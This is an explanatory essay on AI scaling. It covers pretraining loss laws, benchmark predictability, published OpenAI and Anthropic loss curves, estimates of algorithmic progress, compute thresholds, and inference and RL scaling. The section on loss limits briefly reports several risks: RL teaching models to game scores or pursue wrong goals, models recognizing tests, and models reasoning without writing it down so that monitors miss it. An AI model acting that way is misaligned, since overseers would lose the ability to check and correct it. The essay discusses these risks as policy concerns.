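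"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which determines how quickly parameter updates shrink during training. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for runs of every length, and a schedule meant for a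 long run makes a short one look worse than it should. To test their conclusion, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and scored 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is that from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

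The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two larger models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Its last row gives the perplexity, e^L, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
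| Training FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Total loss, with E | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above E, so the first lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. Because most tokens are easy to predict, a small drop in the average loss can reflect a large improvement on the hard ones. For example, a drop of 0.07 could come entirely from one token in 50, such as the answer to a sum, if the model's probability for it rose from 2% to 74%.

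The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had recovered from one of the original charts, and estimated E at 1.82. With their constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. The formula also covers only the cost of training. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

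Developers can nonetheless use such laws to plan very large runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code.

### From loss to test scores

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested whether training compute also predicts benchmark scores. Owen used results from eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, fitted curves to the smaller models, and checked the predictions against models with up to ten times more compute. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, the mean error was 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the typical error was 18 points, which is better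 than guessing but means that a model forecast to score 50% could easily score about 32% or 68%.

A lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee a higher score, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model is given a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability of 1% to the right option as a continuation, and 0.8% to the most likely wrong option. A larger model assigns them 2% and 3%. The loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 3.9, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

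The researchers traced this effect question by question through five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The log-probability of the right answer was closely related to compute. The relationship weakened when they compared the right answer's probability with those of the listed alternatives, and weakened further when they scored each answer only as right or wrong. This effect can make scores unpredictable even when each answer is a single letter, so it is a separate problem from the all-or-nothing scoring behind many apparent jumps.

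In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance in only 39% of cases. On the other tasks, performance was erratic, showed no trend, got worse as loss fell, or improved suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. For example, measuring loss on a different body of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Most of the models were small by frontier standards, so some of the tasks without a trend may simply have been too hard for them.

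A model's general level of ability predicts its performance better than compute alone does. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used scores from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. One number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation across standard benchmarks, much as a single ECI score summarizes many tests. Within a family of models, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from each FLOP. After adjusting for this difference, the researchers could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models. However, forecasters can't know how efficient a new family will be until someone has tested some of its models.

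*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting agents' scores. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of capability, such as a rating based on human votes, then use that to predict the score. The paper's forecasts for frontier agents use release date rather than compute. Release date doesn't explain why scores improve, but it is public, while the training compute of leading models usually isn't.

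### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders also had little data on the losses of frontier models. That November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to thezvi, GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5's was about the same as GPT-4.5's.

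Microsoft then tested the base model of its MAI-2 on OpenAI's dataset and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two losses are comparable because both companies used the same text and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, comes from different data. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare the curve's shape with OpenAI's, but not its height.

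Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

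Loss is therefore not a general measure of progress, because it leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. It still measures something that matters, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o and neither was a reasoning model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a low loss roughly indicates a model's minimum capability, but not how capable it could become.

These examples come from the period when developers first applied RL to reasoning on a large scale, so they may make the connection between loss and capability look weaker than it is. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this connection more systematically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula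 that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date.

For two models with the same loss, the formula predicts that the newer one scores 6.9 ECI points higher for each year between them (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier advanced by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of its progress isn't reflected in loss. The result was about the same whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material. This partly answers critics of OpenAI's chart, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspect its shape comes from measuring loss on code while developers were training more on code.

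However, nineteen models is a small sample, and some developers of open models may have trained on the output of stronger closed models. If so, part of the improvement at equal loss still depends on the closed models' better pretraining.

### Loss as a limit on development

When Pachocki published OpenAI's data, he proposed shared limits that would each hold until developers reached a specific milestone in monitoring, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He argues for including loss because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and because new abilities have appeared as it fell, including some that nobody was testing for. The mathematical discoveries came at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know which. He also thinks that AI could produce a similar run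 of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

A limit on loss would also cover improvements in method, which a limit on compute misses. A developer that found a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute could then reach a lower loss without exceeding a compute limit, but a loss limit would still stop it at the same point. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers a loss limit for this reason.

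Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he objects that a limit on loss alone would stop the wrong models. It would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. If Ivanov's results carry over to closed models, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

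Developers could also manipulate the measure. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable but still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns some tokens a probability of zero. A developer might use a subtler version of this trick to get a strong model past a limit based on perplexity.

Kaplan's most serious worry is that the limit could make models less safe. Developers might build smaller base models and train them harder with RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家 lists automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that larger base models are safer, because there are only four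 models and Kaplan warns that larger ones are better at recognizing tests. He also concedes that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's concern about monitoring.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including that written reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. Another problem is that nobody knows the irreducible loss, the E in the scaling law, for OpenAI's code. If E were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove over a third of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove about an eighth. Equal drops in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in capability, and a limit chosen in advance could be much tighter or looser than it looks.

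Kaplan wants developers to combine a capability index such as the ECI with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than rely on a single loss limit. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. The two proposals are closer than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki never asked for loss to be the only measure. Kaplan is right that loss can't set an upper bound on capability, but developers can track it during pretraining, whereas they can calculate an index score only by testing an existing model. Loss would work better as an early warning within a wider set of limits than as the limit itself.

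### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

Two years before this debate, many people thought that further pretraining would bring little improvement. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes the evidence at the end of 2024. Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI's next big model, Orion, improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised to release a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, that year, but then removed the date from its website.

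SemiAnalysis, a company that studies the chip industry, replied that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as expected. It said Anthropic used the model internally instead of releasing it, to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers. This made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI wrote that the two accounts could both be true, because a dramatically better model would have found buyers even at a very high price.

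OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a disappointed reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-5 followed that summer and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another 100-fold increase would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

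*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws in several countries were largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the route to more advanced AI, just as developers were turning to reasoning.

A shortage of chips explains much of the retreat. According to Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run with 100 times the compute would occupy around 800,000 H100s for the same period. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months.

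Cost explains most of the rest. Developers had found that training a model to reason gave gains comparable to those of a bigger pretraining run at a small fraction of the price. Transformer also reports that few data centres were large enough for such a run, so most companies would have had to spread it across several sites, which is less efficient. On this view, GPT-4.5 was a poor investment, not evidence of a technical limit. Its AECI score fits this view. It was ten points above GPT-4o's, but o1 had already scored more than 15 points above GPT-4o without a better base model.

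OpenAI's losses fell below 0.8 in 2026, far below GPT-4.5's 0.876, so pretraining had clearly not run out of improvements. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the compute that had built up in the meantime. This matches OpenAI's explanation, which credits long-term research and investment in compute for most of the drop and automation by AI for a smaller part. Neither account shows how much of the improvement came from scale alone. Someone convinced that pretraining had hit a wall could still argue that more compute with 2024 methods would have brought little, although the smooth scaling laws give no reason to expect a sudden stop.

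### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year remains the best long-run figure, but it may not describe the newest frontier models. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.2 years. Transformer reports You's view that a hundredfold larger model every two years is unrealistic because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year, but that one every three years might be feasible because it would require about fivefold growth. The pause after GPT-4 was therefore partly a return to a pace companies could sustain.

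If the largest training runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok-3 in February 2025, they would have risen from 10²⁶ FLOP to more than 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. You (2025) didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to check whether the largest runs have kept to the trend, and outside estimates can be far off. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the trend would give for the largest runs.

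## Separating better methods from more compute

Anthropic's models kept improving with far less compute than expected from the trend, so much of the gain must have come from better methods. Researchers call this contribution algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an equally capable one takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, algorithmic progress was fivefold that year.

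Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much of AI's improvement extra compute can explain and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way productivity is measured by economists, who estimate how much of a country's growth extra labour and capital can explain and credit the rest to better technology. In AI, the remainder also includes whatever researchers failed to measure, such as better data.

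Separating the effects of better methods and more compute is difficult because nearly every frontier model has had more of both than its predecessor. When researchers fit a formula to past models, they can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Compute also helps researchers find new methods, because they need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%.

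### Splitting a year's gain

Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. They related each model's capability C, on the scale behind the ECI, to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. There was enough data to estimate k for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points.

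They then calculated b for other models by subtracting k × ln F from each model's capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have required e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the contribution of better methods leaves about 0.25 for compute, which corresponds to compute growing roughly 4.5 times a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2. On these figures, better methods produced 54% of the total gain. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%.

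The match with Epoch AI's figure doesn't confirm the split. Since b is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute, the two parts would have to add up for any value of k if both rates came from the same models. The two sets of models differ slightly because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from another model's output, when calculating b.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

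| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Less of the improvement is attributed to compute, and a developer would need more compute to match the rest. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so although six is a reasonable central estimate, plausible values run from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

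### Gains that grow with scale

Earlier estimates were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. This estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. That probably explains part of the gap between threefold and sixfold a year.

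In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the transformer's main predecessor), gives 21.7-fold, but the improvements combined achieved only 7.9-fold.

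Much of the missing progress appeared when the researchers trained models of several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The gain from switching to transformers was 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did, instead of following the 2020 advice, multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

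If a method's advantage grows with scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue even if no one invents anything new. For example, if the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it grows by 54% a year for a developer whose compute grows 4.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison.

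*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents these results as conclusive evidence against a single efficiency multiplier for all scales. That seems too strong. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. The researchers also didn't test changes in data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign in historical results of methods whose advantage grows with scale. But larger models in those results also tended to be newer, which makes the effects of size and release date hard to separate. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence, even though their exact multipliers are doubtful.

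### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it measures how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average decline was 57-fold a year and the median 16-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is very sensitive to a few models. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

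One critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the result, since they had a reputation for using a lot of compute inefficiently and would be easy to match with less. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16, so they explain only a small part of the result. It is harder to dismiss the objections that newer models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, would fall roughly 13-fold in one year.

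Much of the disagreement with lower estimates comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve if compute stayed fixed, which Ho and colleagues put at about 0.3 units a year (0.1 to 0.5), or 7 ECI points. Catching up is easier in some ways because the follower knows the goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's methods or output. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for an old capability therefore doesn't mean that a frontier developer gains as much as it would from 60 times more compute.

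Catch-up figures can also understate progress because, as Hernandez and Brown point out, the measurement begins only once somebody has reached the capability. The methods of 2012 might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to write a working program. A measurement that starts with the first model to write one leaves out the work that reduced the compute to a feasible amount.

Some evidence points to much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines thousands of public models and finds that the best performance reliably achieved with a given amount of compute stayed stable over time on most tasks, with mathematical reasoning the main exception. These results are hard to reconcile with a large, uniform gain in efficiency. They fit better with the possibility that recent methods helped most with reasoning, or at scales that few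 public models reach.

### Compute missing from the total

Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small one on its answers, and the small model is nearly as good. Counting only the small model's training compute gives a hundredfold reduction. That reduction is real for anyone who already has access to the large model, but it doesn't show that the developer could have reached the same capability with 10²⁴ FLOP without first training the large one.

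Followers also benefit in less direct ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can copy proven techniques or buy the same training material more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

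Better data causes a similar problem. Choosing or writing good training text can improve a model without adding to the FLOP of its final training run, even if another model used a lot of compute to write or filter the text. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better datasets at no more than threefold, but call this estimate highly uncertain. In one comparison they cite, most older web datasets were within threefold of each other in efficiency, but the study's own new dataset gave a tenfold gain.

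### The Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan attributes the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models to algorithmic progress, which he says has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Many of these models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes RL, so a huge, uncounted second stage of training can't explain the low total.

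In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls making a higher guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he roughly halved his estimate of how many chips were involved. He also notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Keeping up with the frontier without using more training compute would take very fast algorithmic progress. With Ho and colleagues' average k, a gain of 14 ECI points a year at fixed compute implies that efficiency rose more than 30-fold a year. This is only a rough illustration, because they estimated k from Llama models that predate large-scale RL on reasoning. Some Claude models may also have learned from larger ones. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its compute totals include training any such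 larger models.

Kaplan's claim that methods have dominated is plausible and fits the estimates that attribute more than half of the gain to methods. But the disclosure concerns only the compute used in training runs. Anthropic also uses compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, so the disclosure doesn't show that methods improved independently of compute.

### Forecasts and legal thresholds

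Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, annual efficiency gains of threefold, sixfold and 16-fold make effective compute grow about 13-fold, 25-fold and 67-fold a year. After three years the highest forecast is about 150 times the lowest, so knowing the exact number of chips does little to narrow a forecast of capability.

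Legal thresholds have a related problem. As methods improve, models trained with less compute than a fixed FLOP limit become as capable as those it was meant to catch. The table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to need only 10²⁵:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
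| 60-fold | 7 months |

Catch-up estimates are the relevant ones here, because the law has to cover everyone who can reach a dangerous capability, including developers who distil. Lowering a threshold tenfold, as Anthropic has recommended since June 2026, may therefore give regulators only about one more year. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect his company more than most others because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

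International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters are vulnerable too. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. His reply is sound for now, but a further tenfold efficiency gain would lower the requirement to 10²⁵ FLOP.

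### If compute grows more slowly

If methods improve independently of compute, a shortage of chips would slow AI progress only partly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead consider a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

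Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months, and annual compute growth then slows from 4.2-fold to about 2-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's doubling time becomes 14 months, and a tenfold increase takes 47 months instead of 23. If methods instead kept supplying 54% of the horizon's original growth regardless of compute, the doubling time would rise only to about nine months, and a tenfold increase would take 30 months. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would eventually stop in Whitfill and colleagues' model, but it would continue at about half speed if methods kept supplying that 54%.

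The historical trend is consistent with both cases, since either could produce steady growth in compute and capability. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that runaway software improvement can't happen without more compute, so it can't be used as evidence against that possibility. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some support to the pessimistic case. Developers might need more compute both to benefit from new methods and to notice them, since an idea that matters at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

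*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests why the slowdown might be milder. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that get more from a fixed amount. How well that would work is unknown, since frontier developers have had little reason to try it.

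## Gains from reinforcement learning and from inference compute

Besides pretraining, developers can spend compute on RL, which changes the model once, or on inference, which uses compute again for every task. The gains from RL and inference are hard to separate because models learned through RL to make good use of long reasoning.

### Ways to spend compute on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write more before it answers. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a model can split a problem into steps, find a contradiction and try another approach. A user can also generate many separate answers and select one by running tests, taking the most common answer, or scoring each attempt with another model. In search, a model scores partial solutions, and the system extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

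Teams of agents that divide a task or share what they find clearly save time, but it is less clear that they accomplish more per token. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents using the same number of tokens. It also describes an attack that might have failed without the exploits that agents shared on a message board. Large teams don't guarantee a good product either. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a team of agents at the coding company Cursor built a web browser from scratch that worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

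### Repeated sampling needs a selector

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the user still has to identify the right answers, which number about two in 100. Choosing the most common answer fails if any wrong answer appears more often than the right one. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones would pass about two right and five wrong answers on average, and picking one of these at random would give the right answer only 29% of the time.

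The 87% figure also depends on the 2% chance applying to every problem. If 2% is instead the average for a benchmark where the model has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 49% of the benchmark.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. The researchers used the benchmark's own grading tests to identify correct attempts. A programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests, so the 56% is an upper limit on what the method would achieve in practice.

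Without such tests, most of the benefit disappeared. On a sample of contest maths problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, while the best result from voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model almost always produced the right answer eventually, but these methods rarely selected it when it appeared in only a few attempts.

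Repeated sampling can still save money when checking the answers is cheap. At the prices of the time, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for better ways to use the same amount of inference compute. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 to revise their own answers or to rate each step of a solution, then tested them on contest maths. Revision worked best on easier problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right. On harder problems, search or a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked better. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, with about a quarter of the compute. But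 the researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and didn't count the compute this took, so the saving would be smaller in practice.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models and found that no method was best in every case. But performance kept rising with compute when the best method was used for each budget.

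### The price of a straight line

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a school maths contest. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked out from the spacing that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute.

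On the inference chart, that hundredfold increase raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. If the line is exactly straight, each further 10 points multiplies the compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15:

| Accuracy | Compute per question | Added for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 22 | 12 |
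| 70% | 46 | 25 |
| 80% | 100 | 54 |

The last 10 points took about 46 times as much compute as the first 10. On a linear axis, the same data would rise steeply and then flatten. The logarithmic axis is reasonable for such a wide range, but a reader who takes the straight line for steady returns will badly underestimate the compute needed for further gains. More generally, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that steady gains from all kinds of compute have depended on exponential growth in inputs, which can't continue forever.

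The line can't stay straight either, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots scores against the number of tokens used and finds that the average of the ten best models in each range levels off. This plateau may come from the test set-up as well as the models, because an agent that has run out of turns or memory can't use more tokens.

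### How much RL contributed

A reasoning model gives better answers than its base model at the same length, and it can also make use of much longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these two gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, and measured how far the base model's score fell below that line. He counted that gap as the direct gain from RL, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer answers.

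| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

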